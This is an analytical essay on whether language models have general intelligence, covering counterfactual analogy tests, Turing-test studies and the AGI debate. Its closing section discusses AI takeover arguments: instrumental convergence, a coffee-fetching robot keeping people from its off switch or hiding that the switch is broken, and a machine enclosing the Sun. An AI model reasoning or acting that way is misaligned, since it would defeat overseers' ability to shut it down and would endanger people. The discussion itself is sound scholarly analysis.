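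This result shows that the probability a model gives a sentence isn't a judgment of whether the sentence is grammatical. It doesn't cast doubt on the pairs, where the two sentences have nearly the same words and the model usually gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Having to answer in words is an extra burden when the test is for sensitivity to the agreement between "child" and "has", but it is the ability under test when the question is whether the model can tell people which of their sentences are ungrammatical. Researchers can't determine from Hu and Frank's data which of these abilities they ought to care about.

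### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, how should *i j k l* change? Most people answer *i j k m*. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised such puzzles to study how people draw analogies. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3 on these puzzles and three other kinds of analogy. GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of letter puzzle.

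GPT-3 had seen the alphabet many times in training, so it might have relied on familiar sequences. Researchers can check for this by changing the conditions of a task while keeping the reasoning the same. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the term "counterfactual tasks" for such variants. A general method should work about as well under the new conditions, while a method that depends on the usual conditions should do worse.

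Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, gave analogy puzzles to more than 130 people and three GPT models. With each puzzle they showed an altered alphabet, in which they had moved between two and twenty letters or replaced the letters with symbols. People solved 75% of the puzzles and did about equally well with every alphabet. GPT-3 solved 49% and GPT-4 45%, and their scores fell as the alphabet became less familiar. Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models lacked the generality of human analogy-making.

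In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) suspected that GPT-4 understood the analogies in shuffled-alphabet problems but lost count of the letters' positions. In one such alphabet, *b f z t* are letters 6 to 9 and *n* is letter 10. Changing *b f z t* to *b f z n* moves the last letter one place along. To make the same change to *p d i c*, letters 21 to 24, the solver has to replace *c* with letter 25, *s*.

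The researchers let GPT-4 write and run code without telling it what the code should do. It wrote programs that looked up each letter's position, and then did about as well as people. Without code it solved only 21.7% of the puzzles. A version that could run code but was instructed not to use it solved 22.5%, so the improvement came from running the code. Reasoning in words before answering helped less. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

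In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell reply that one only needs to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the new alphabet, not know that *b* is the sixth letter. They point out that GPT-4 had named the next letter correctly almost every time they asked. This is compatible with the 10.8%, because GPT-4 could apparently take one step along the alphabet but was bad at recognising how many steps separated two letters. Solving the puzzle requires recognising the step before repeating it. Webb and his colleagues treat that recognition as counting, which people happen to find easy, while Lewis and Mitchell treat it as part of seeing the analogy.

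Lewis and Mitchell also report failures that don't involve counting. One test used grids of digits with one entry missing, originally always at the bottom right. When they moved the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was, so it had not misread the grid. In another test, the model had to pick the story analogous to a given one. It chose correctly for all 18 stories when the right answer came first, but for only 13 when that answer came second. People scored 78% in either order.

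A defender of GPT-4 could look for another auxiliary factor, such as the position of the gap. When the gap is at the bottom right, GPT-4 can answer by continuing the text, which is what language models learn to do. To support this explanation, someone would have to show that GPT-4's performance recovers when it is allowed to copy out the grid first, in an order that puts the gap last.

### Towers and river crossings

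In 2025, researchers at Apple made a broader claim about reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used puzzles that they could make harder by making them bigger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, the models' success rate collapsed to zero, and the researchers saw this as evidence of a basic limit to the models' reasoning.

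Critics replied that the tests themselves had caused some of the failures. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and more than a million for 20. A model that has to list every move may run out of space even if it could state the rule that generates them. In another puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river by boat, and certain people must not be left together without their partners. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so failing to solve it should not count against a model, although recognising that it is impossible would deserve credit.

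A limit on the length of answers can excuse a failure only if the full solution would not have fitted. A Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, which fit on a few pages, so the limit does not explain a model's failure there. Occasional slips may explain it instead. If a player makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and a single error spoils the answer, she will solve 77% of towers with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and under 2% with 12, even if she understands the rule equally well in each case. Whether slips are an auxiliary factor again depends on the ability being tested. They are if the test is meant to show whether she has grasped the rule, but not if it is meant to show whether she can carry out a procedure with a thousand steps.

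### Solving the problem another way

Mechanistic chauvinism is a bias in judging machines that succeed. Millière and Rathkopf summarise it as "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds". The network in their addition example counts as competent because its method is general. A table of memorised sums would not, because it has no answer for a sum that nobody entered. It would need nearly 10^20 entries to cover every pair of ten-digit numbers.

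The programs that GPT-4 wrote for the shuffled alphabet are a good test of this idea. Lewis and Mitchell object that turning letters into numbers violates the spirit of the puzzles, since Hofstadter and Mitchell had meant to keep arithmetic out of them. Alone, this objection would be close to chauvinism, because the method gave correct answers to new puzzles. Webb and colleagues add that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. But Lewis and Mitchell also point out that the code helped less with sorting a jumbled sequence or repairing a faulty one. Millière and Rathkopf's standard allows this second objection, because it concerns how general the method is.

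Researchers can also have a good reason to care whether a machine works as people do. A psychologist who wants to use a language model to explain how humans draw analogies needs one that draws them in a similar way, so a program that reaches the correct answer differently is of no use to her. She would be mistaken only if she concluded that such a machine can't solve analogies.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities should serve only as a first guide to studying language models. They are answering the objection that human thinking is the only appropriate yardstick, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language and the models learn from text that humans wrote. They borrow from the philosopher Ali Boyle the notion of an "investigative kind", a category that researchers start from and may revise as they learn more. For example, researchers can use psychologists'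 idea of human memory to look for something similar in a model, without deciding in advance what they must find.

They add that whether a model has an ability should be an empirical question. If someone defines reasoning as something only neurons can do, no experiment could show that a silicon chip reasons. They therefore want definitions that describe the steps of a process without specifying the material that carries it out. They expect researchers to move back and forth between tests and the mechanisms they discover, and perhaps to develop new categories that suit machines better than the human ones.

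This is a convincing answer to anyone who treats human abilities as necessary conditions for intelligence. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to say that machines have overtaken people, because that comparison needs categories that fit both. Suppose researchers replaced "memory" with three new categories that describe language models well and people badly. They would understand the models better, but they could no longer say whose memory was superior.

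### When an excuse can be wrong

Millière and Rathkopf define competence by what a system could do under ideal conditions. But if those conditions are generous enough, almost anything counts as competent. Someone who had never played chess would count as a brilliant player if they had Deep Blue's program on paper and enough time to follow it, although the skill would be in the program.

Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions that an auxiliary demand must meet. It has to make performance worse, and it has to be conceptually separate from the ability under test. An experiment can check whether a factor makes performance worse, provided that whoever blames the factor says what result would prove them wrong:

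| Test | What defenders of the models blame | A result that would refute them |
|---|---|---|
| Nested sentences | The models saw no examples | Chinchilla still fails after seeing examples |
| Grammaticality | The models had to answer a question | The probabilities are no better a guide than the answers |
| Shuffled alphabet | Counting | GPT-4 still fails when it can run code |
| Tower of Hanoi | The length of the solution | The models fail on towers with short solutions |

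Hu and Frank, Lampinen, and Webb and his colleagues all tested their explanations with experiments that could have refuted them but did not. Webb and his colleagues tested theirs most thoroughly, because they also measured GPT-4's difficulty with distances between letters separately from the puzzles.

It is harder to settle whether a factor is separate from the ability under test, because what the word "analogy" covers can't be determined by experiment. One useful check is whether the help could have supplied the ability by itself. A program that gives the positions of letters doesn't show which change to copy, so GPT-4 still had to work that out. The check is harder to apply when the help is training. In 2015 researchers in China reported that rhesus monkeys, which normally fail the mirror test, passed it after weeks of practice at touching spots on their faces that a laser had irritated.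 Sceptics replied that the researchers had taught the monkeys the response that was supposed to be evidence of self-recognition.

A claim of competence becomes unfalsifiable when its defenders meet every new failure with a new excuse and test none of them. Even excuses that pass their tests narrow the claimed ability if there are enough of them. Suppose experiments showed that GPT-4 can draw analogies as long as it has help with counting, the gap comes last and the right answer comes first. Each condition might be a genuine auxiliary factor, but an ability that depends on so many conditions is narrow, as Lewis and Mitchell claimed.

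Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model for a general mechanism and for whatever obstructs it. Researchers did this with the small networks that learned clock sums. It is harder with large models, and impossible for outsiders when a company keeps its model's internals secret. Millière and Rathkopf also warn that a pattern found inside a network can look meaningful but contribute little to what the network does.

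Most of the models in these experiments are now obsolete. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and GPT-4 from 2023, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left reasoning models for later work. Current models usually reason at length before they answer, and many can run code, so they can readily get the kind of help GPT-4 needed with the shuffled alphabet. The old failures are therefore weak evidence against the claim that today's models have general intelligence. They don't support the claim either, because a model that no longer has trouble with counting may still fail when a gap is in an unusual place. Testing for this requires new puzzles, because the published ones may now be in the training data.

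Forecasters need to distinguish a model's performance from its competence. If a model lacks an ability, people may have to wait for a better model, but if something in the set-up suppresses the ability, a small change can suddenly let the model use it, as a change of harness did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. A hospital that wants software to read prescriptions can ignore the distinction, since a misread dose harms the patient whatever caused the error.

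## The claim that machines already have human-level intelligence

Some researchers think language models have already passed enough tests to show that they have human-level intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes in their *Nature* Comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and call the evidence clear. The group consists of two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made the claim earlier, comparing language models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was general-purpose although its successors were far better. But Chen and colleagues rest their case on fairness, arguing that anyone who judged machines as people judge one another would have to agree.

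### The argument from fairness

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the main steps, which run roughly like this:

1. A system has general intelligence if its abilities are broad and deep enough. Nobody can draw an exact line, but there are clear cases. People have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.
2. No individual person knows everything or can do every task, so general intelligence requires neither.
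3. People credit one another with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside anyone's head.
4. Demanding more of machines than of people is anthropocentric bias.
5. Language models now do things that would be more than enough if a person did them.
6. So language models have general intelligence.

Judging from people's behaviour that they are intelligent is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. If a new colleague explains a proof, simplifies it for a beginner and finds a mistake in it, the best explanation is that she understands it. Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence and set aside LeCun's view that they don't.

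In an account for the University of California, Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues say that the best models have reached the first two levels.

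Several of the objections they answer concern differences between models and people. They reply to the objection that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories. They argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since people would credit an alien who communicated only by radio with intelligence, and the physicist Stephen Hawking remained just as intelligent when he could hardly move. Nor does it require setting one's own goals, they argue, because the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent if it gave accurate answers to whatever people asked. Models need far more examples than children do, but they argue that slow learning doesn't make the resulting ability any less, since a chess master who took ten years to learn can play as well as one who took a single year.

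These replies vary in strength. Hawking was 21 when doctors diagnosed his illness, so his case shows that someone can keep general intelligence after losing the use of his body, but not that someone can acquire it without a body. The reply about chess masters works for anyone who measures skill, but not for Chollet, who measures how efficiently a system learns. The slower learner would be at a disadvantage if the rules of chess changed.

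### What the 73% measures

The best-known figure in the Comment comes from a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) described an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. He then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

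*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a version of the test in which the interrogator chats with a person and a machine at the same time and has five minutes to pick the person. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment.) The players were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games that counted. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human, which would be 50% if they were guessing.

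| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to behave like a shy 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture. The model was to answer mostly in fewer than five words, leave off full stops, and not show or pretend to wide knowledge. These instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it better at reasoning. Without them, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA, though nobody thinks the two are close in intelligence. Some interrogators took ELIZA for a person because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

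Turing foresaw that an interrogator might recognise the machine by its accuracy at arithmetic, and said that the machine would make mistakes on purpose. In Jones and Bergen's games, one of the best reasons for judging a witness to be human was that the witness didn't know something. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and mostly made small talk.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. They also argue that superficial tricks can't explain the whole result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person each time. But the real person may have lost for superficial reasons too, such as writing in careful, complete sentences. The 73% is therefore weak support for Chen and colleagues, who say that general intelligence doesn't have to resemble human intelligence. Their argument depends much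 more on the expert level.

### Knowing how the machine works

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter *Nature* printed in April, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that people should not judge machines the way they judge one another. He calls the symmetry between humans and machines "fictitious". The concept of intelligence comes from the human case, he argues, and because nobody fully understands how the mind works, there is no rival explanation of what people say and do. He thinks language models' output can be explained without intelligence, because engineers built the models to predict the next token. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, he adds that a system can be too complicated to trace step by step without being mysterious.

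Where a concept comes from doesn't determine what it applies to. People learned what flight was from birds and insects, but aeroplanes fly too. The point about rival explanations is more serious, but the same reasoning would also apply to people. If neuroscientists one day understood the brain completely, they would have a sufficient explanation of everything people say, and nobody would have grounds to call people intelligent. An engineer who can explain every step of a chess program has explained how it plays well, which is no reason to deny that it does.

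"Predicting the next token" also describes the task a model was trained on, but explains little about how the model does it. The small networks that learned clock sums switched from memorised answers to a general method while their training task stayed the same. Vannacci says he would accept evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. But no machine could provide such evidence if "mechanism" means everything that happens inside it.

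In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better argument from the same asymmetry. He points out that an inference to the best explanation must consider everything one knows. In a grocery store, a quick look is normally enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. Someone who knew that people had spent years making imitation fruit, and that some of it might be on the shelf, would be right to want more evidence. Engineers built language models from human writing, so the same words are weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from a model than when they come from a person.

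This seems right, and it undermines the premise that demanding more of machines is always bias. A standard is anthropocentric only if there is no good reason for it, and Maudlin gives one. But his reason justifies inspecting machines more closely, just as a shopper who is suspicious of a pear can cut it open.

Maudlin goes further and says that no output, however good, could be enough on its own to show that a machine is intelligent. Someone could in principle write a table with a good reply to every possible conversation, and a machine that looked up its replies there would not be intelligent. If the interrogator's first message has twenty words, each chosen from a list of a thousand, the table needs 10^60 entries for that message alone. Maudlin answers that the size does not matter, because the example is about the concept of intelligence. He is right that intelligence is not the same as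 giving good answers. But Chen and colleagues want to explain the behaviour of machines that exist, and a table that nobody could build cannot explain it.

They can also agree with him about the table. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces their claim to functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do, not what they are made of. Many functionalists care about how a system's parts work together as well as the answers it gives, and a table has hardly any parts that work together. On that view, behaviour is evidence of intelligence, and evidence from inside the model could strengthen or overturn the conclusion drawn from behaviour.

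### Success on tests and generality

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and his colleagues Quattrociocchi and Capraro also wrote to *Nature*, disputing the premise that the models have done enough to count as generally intelligent. In a longer version of the letter, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that success on benchmarks doesn't entail general intelligence, because benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions and companies increasingly train their models on similar material. They mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its ignorance much as GPT-4.5's persona did.

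They also cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing. A model that picks the right diagnosis without the scan must be relying on something else. In another experiment, people and models rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models usually gave a confident answer.

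Chen and colleagues say that no single test is definitive and that evidence accumulates, so they could accept that no benchmark entails general intelligence. But many tests with the same weakness provide little evidence even when combined. If a model scores the same on a medical exam with or without the scans, passing ten similar exams is no better evidence that it can read scans.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues overstate their case when they write that similar behaviour alone gives no insight into the processes behind it. Their own evidence against the models is behavioural. The experimenters found the difference in how news was judged by examining more of the behaviour, including the confidence expressed in the answers.

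These critics also accuse people who say AGI has arrived of lowering the standard. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) quotes Capraro's summary, that general intelligence used to mean robustness, generalisation and reliability and now means doing what people do on benchmarks. The critics cite Legg and Hutter for the original standard. Legg and Hutter's definition covers an enormous range of environments, which supports the critics' complaint about narrow tests. But the formula counts only the rewards an agent earns, however it earns them, so it doesn't support their complaint about definitions based on behaviour.

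Their doubts about whether models could handle novelty had strong support at the time. A month after the Comment appeared, OpenAI's best model scored close to zero on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's much higher score in September is good evidence against the view that models can't cope with new problems at all, though the games test only one kind of novelty.

### Gold and fool's gold

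The philosopher Edward Feser attacks the definition. Chen and colleagues start from the idea of "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, makes three objections:

- The definition is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence".
- It is too broad, because a mere simulation of intelligence would meet it. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he hasn't found pyrite.
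- It lists things that follow from intelligence, such as mathematics and language, and leaves out what intelligence is. For Feser, that is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

Feser is right that it would beg the question to rely on the definition alone to show that a model isn't merely simulating intelligence. But people could tell gold from pyrite long before anyone could define gold by what it was made of, because they had a test that the imitation would fail. Gold flattens under a hammer, while pyrite shatters.

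Feser thinks no such test is necessary, because everyone already knows how computers work. He compares them to conjurers like Penn and Teller, whose tricks, however good, aren't magic because they are done by sleight of hand. Similarly, he says, a computer responds to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings, so it can at best simulate intelligence.

The comparison works for magic because magic, by definition, can't use ordinary means, but Feser's definition of intelligence doesn't rule out ordinary means. Nerve cells also respond to chemicals and voltages rather than meanings, yet people understand what they read. Feser can reject this parallel because he believes the human intellect is not material. Someone who doesn't share that belief has no reason yet to think that a machine's reasoning must be fake. A simulated addition gives the right total, while a simulated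 storm doesn't make anything wet, so Feser would have to show that reasoning is more like a storm than like addition.

### When a higher standard is fair

Turing suspected that many objections to thinking machines came from a wish that machines could not think. He described a "Heads in the Sand" objection, that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so one had better hope that they can't. He wrote that people like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation, and that intellectuals feel this most strongly because they value thinking most. He thought such people needed consolation more than refutation. Mikhail Belkin, who co-wrote the Comment, likewise told Johnson that the topic is emotionally charged because it challenges human exceptionalism.

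Turing also noticed the habit now called moving the goalposts. People grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insist that no machine will ever do *X*, where *X* might be learning from experience, having a sense of humour or enjoying strawberries and cream. When somebody describes a method by which a machine could do *X*, they find the method "rather base".

A critic who badly wants people to be superior may still have found a real fault in a test, and companies that sell AI also have a motive to find the tests convincing. A higher standard is more likely to be fair if there was a reason for it apart from the machine's success, and if the critic would apply it to people too.

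The imitation game itself has changed in a fair way. In an earlier experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each interrogator talked to a single witness and said whether it was human. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, real people 67% and ELIZA 22%. An interrogator who called everybody human would have passed every machine. An interrogator who has to choose between two witnesses can't do that, and can compare the machine with an actual person. This change made the test harder for machines, but it corrected a fault that anyone could have pointed out beforehand, and it applied to both witnesses alike.

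A critic shows bias if she refuses to credit a model with general intelligence until it revolutionises a science. Hardly anyone has done that, yet she doesn't conclude that most people lack general intelligence. The requirement would be fair if someone had claimed that the machine was superhuman.

### Two accusations about the human case

Chen and colleagues accuse their critics of anthropocentrism for treating incidental human features, such as having a body, as necessary for intelligence. Vannacci and Maudlin in effect accuse Chen and colleagues of anthropomorphism for crediting machines with a human trait on evidence that would establish it only in humans.

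Those who claim that machines already have human-level intelligence have also been accused of anthropocentrism themselves. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it bias when critics include controlling a body. They could reply that moving isn't a cognitive task, but then they would need to say what makes a task cognitive, as Feser asked them to do. Will Conner adds that hardly any expert thinks intelligence requires a human body, since many consider some molluscs intelligent. The serious claim is that intelligence requires feedback from an environment, which an octopus has in plenty.

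The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question of whether machines have human-level intelligence. It argues that human-level intelligence is a loose collection of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. This view fits models whose abilities are very uneven, but it doesn't settle the disagreements, because the two sides also expect different things of the models.

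### Evidence that would separate the sides

The dispute with Marcus and his colleagues is the easiest to test. Researchers could write new tasks after a model's training had ended, change the conditions in ways that don't trouble people, give people and models the same instructions, and record the confidence expressed in each answer. If the models did worse than people on unfamiliar tasks, or gave wrong answers with as much confidence as right ones, Marcus would be right about them. If they did as well as people across many fields, he would have to give up the claim that they lack generality or find another reason for it.

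Experimenters would still need to check whether a poor result had a cause other than a lack of intelligence. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion at Leiter Reports, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He explains that they learn from written opinions, which often leave out the judge's real reasons, such as views on social policy. Another contributor objects that this is ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. An experimenter could test the objection by telling a model about the unwritten reasons and seeing whether it then decided as judges do.

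Answering Maudlin's doubts requires evidence about how the models work internally. One contributor to Leiter Reports recommends experiments that alter a model's internal state to find out whether it follows an identifiable procedure. If it uses a general procedure, its answers should change in the way one would expect from that procedure, even on problems it has never seen, whereas they shouldn't if it relies on stored answers. The same contributor cites results for and against the idea that models represent the world systematically. Such experiments could show that a model isn't like the look-up table, but not yet that it thinks as people do, because, as Maudlin admits, nobody understands how people think. Requiring that similarity without a further reason would be mechanistic chauvinism.

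Feser calls his claim a conceptual point and denies that it is a rival explanation of the evidence, so no experiment would settle the matter for him. When readers of his blog asked what task he thought computers would never manage, another reader answered for him that no performance, however impressive, would amount to thinking. If that is his position, he could accept every future test result and still reject the conclusion that Chen and colleagues draw from such results.

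The argument about goals is partly about what "general intelligence" means and partly about whether language models could form goals of their own. Conner finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. The example of the Oracle of Delphi doesn't show that he is wrong, since someone who holds this view would deny that such an oracle was generally intelligent. A contributor to Leiter Reports suspects that language models don't form their own goals mostly because the companies that sell them decided against it, since models that did would be unpredictable and a safety risk. The contributor also points to research on artificial agents that generate their own goals.

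## Whether feared machine goals are copies of human ones

A machine that could defeat everyone on Earth might not want to, so fear of a takeover depends on a claim about goals as well as abilities. Critics say that people reach this claim through anthropomorphism, by projecting their own motives onto machines. Some critics think the projected motive is a drive to dominate, while another thinks it is the need for a place to live.

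### The drive to dominate

The introduction to *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, by the psychologist Steven Pinker, quotes his complaint that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He traces despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. In ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* he adds that intelligence and the will to power are separate traits that happened to occur together in humans.

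*Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Shermer, 2017) quotes Pinker's suggestion that AI might equally develop "along female lines" and solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone. This only swaps one human model for another, and a machine lacks both testosterone and whatever makes most women less violent than most men.

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argue that artificial intelligence never had to evolve, so it did not develop the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. They say intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. LeCun has since added that even among people, the smartest are not the ones who dominate.

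These are good reasons not to infer from a machine's intelligence that it will be hungry for power, but they don't rule out every way a machine might come to seek it. *The Selfish Machine* quotes LeCun and Zador's premise about natural selection and then questions it. Developers keep the models that sell and drop the rest, which is a kind of selection. However, it is more like dog breeding, which has produced some very docile dogs, than selection in the wild.

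### Fighting over a habitat

Svedic's essay *Singularity and the anthropocentric bias* says that people assume machines would want the human habitat. The argument has four steps:

1. Conflict requires scarce resources that are worth the cost of fighting for them.
2. Machines need little of what people need.
3. Space offers machines better sites than Earth does.
4. So conflict would arise mainly if people tried to control the machines.

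The third step is plausible. A machine doesn't need air or food, and in a suitable orbit a solar panel gets sunlight day and night. The second step is weaker for existing machines. They run on electricity, and their buildings require land, metals and cooling water that people also use. A superintelligent machine would presumably start in such a building, and would need mines, factories and rockets before it could leave.

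The exception in the conclusion is also very large. Companies routinely test, retrain and switch off their models, and Good wanted the first ultraintelligent machine to be docile. If attempts at control cause conflict, the conditions for conflict would exist as soon as somebody built the machine.

### What Pinker shares with Bostrom

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of attaining a goal, and adds that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself" (quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords*, 2016). His view is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A very intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count grains of sand or make paperclips.

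Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom wants people to be wary of anthropomorphising a superintelligence's motives. The best-known argument for fearing such a machine therefore begins with a warning against projecting human motives onto it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes Bostrom as saying that members of a social species might be loyal to their group or resent free-riders, while an artificial mind need not care about such things.

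Pinker concludes that there is no reason to expect cruelty or ambition from a machine, because it didn't evolve. Bostrom points out that there is no reason to expect decency either, since a machine that didn't evolve would presumably lack human mercy too.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people move from this modest claim to a much stronger one about which goals machines are likely to have. Showing that a machine could have a goal does not show that it is likely to. Gallow likewise grants that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random.

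Pinker also objects that a system that turned people into paperclips because it had no other goal would be "artificially stupid". But if goals are extraneous to intelligence, as he says, a machine that finds ingenious ways of making paperclips is intelligent, however foolish its goal seems to people. He also says that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and give it power. This is a separate claim about how well engineers can foresee what they are building, and it may or may not be true.

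### Means to almost any end

The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect a takeover unless it is combined with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Steve Omohundro put forward a version of this claim in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. The means Bostrom lists are surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and gaining more resources. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that realises "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

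The main reply to Pinker and LeCun is that a machine could protect itself without having human drives. A robot sent to fetch coffee would avoid being switched off because it could not then deliver the coffee, even if it had no fear of death. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* with Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish has no ambition or anger, but it defends every pawn because losing pawns usually makes it harder to win.

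The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that this reply repeats the original mistake. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (Boudry, 2026) discusses the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of the crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it. According to a summary in Human Progress, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, instrumental convergence draws too close an analogy between AI and evolved organisms, and properly designed AI systems have conditional goals that people control from outside.

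The orthogonality thesis allows a conditional goal, such as "fetch the coffee unless someone tells you to stop", but such a goal is hard to specify. Suppose that a robot gets 10 points for bringing the coffee and none if someone switches it off. It then has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If it gets 20 points for being switched off, it has a reason to spill the coffee so that someone will switch it off. If it gets 10 points either way, it has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to report that the switch is broken. Researchers call this the shutdown problem. It may have a good solution, but claims about what a "properly designed" machine would do depend largely on finding one.

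### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky wrote his essay in 2024 against people who argued that superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. His answer also applies to Svedic's expectation that machines will find better places than Earth.

Imagine a machine that wants as much energy as possible and surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson shell. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap. The size of the gap follows from Earth's radius *r*, about 6.4 million metres, and its distance from the Sun *d*, about 150 billion metres. Earth blocks sunlight over a disc of area π*r*², while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The fraction that reaches Earth is therefore:

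π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^(−10)

This is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it, because being rich doesn't make him want to. Similarly, a maximiser, which always takes the option that yields the most of what it wants, would close the gap to avoid even this tiny loss.

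Staying near the Sun would also be sensible for a machine. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. Space may well be better than Earth for machines, but some of the best sites in space are between Earth and the Sun.

Svedic first argued that a machine must gain more from conflict than it loses. A machine that built a Dyson shell for its own purposes would not have to fight anyone for the sunlight, and it would lose energy by leaving a gap for light to reach Earth. But such a machine could already build on the scale of the solar system. Svedic's argument has more force for a much weaker machine, which might lose more by taking a power station from people than the electricity is worth.

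People might hope to trade for their sunlight. Under the law of comparative advantage, which goes back to the economist David Ricardo, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia would need 26 hours of work to make them and Sylvania would need 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

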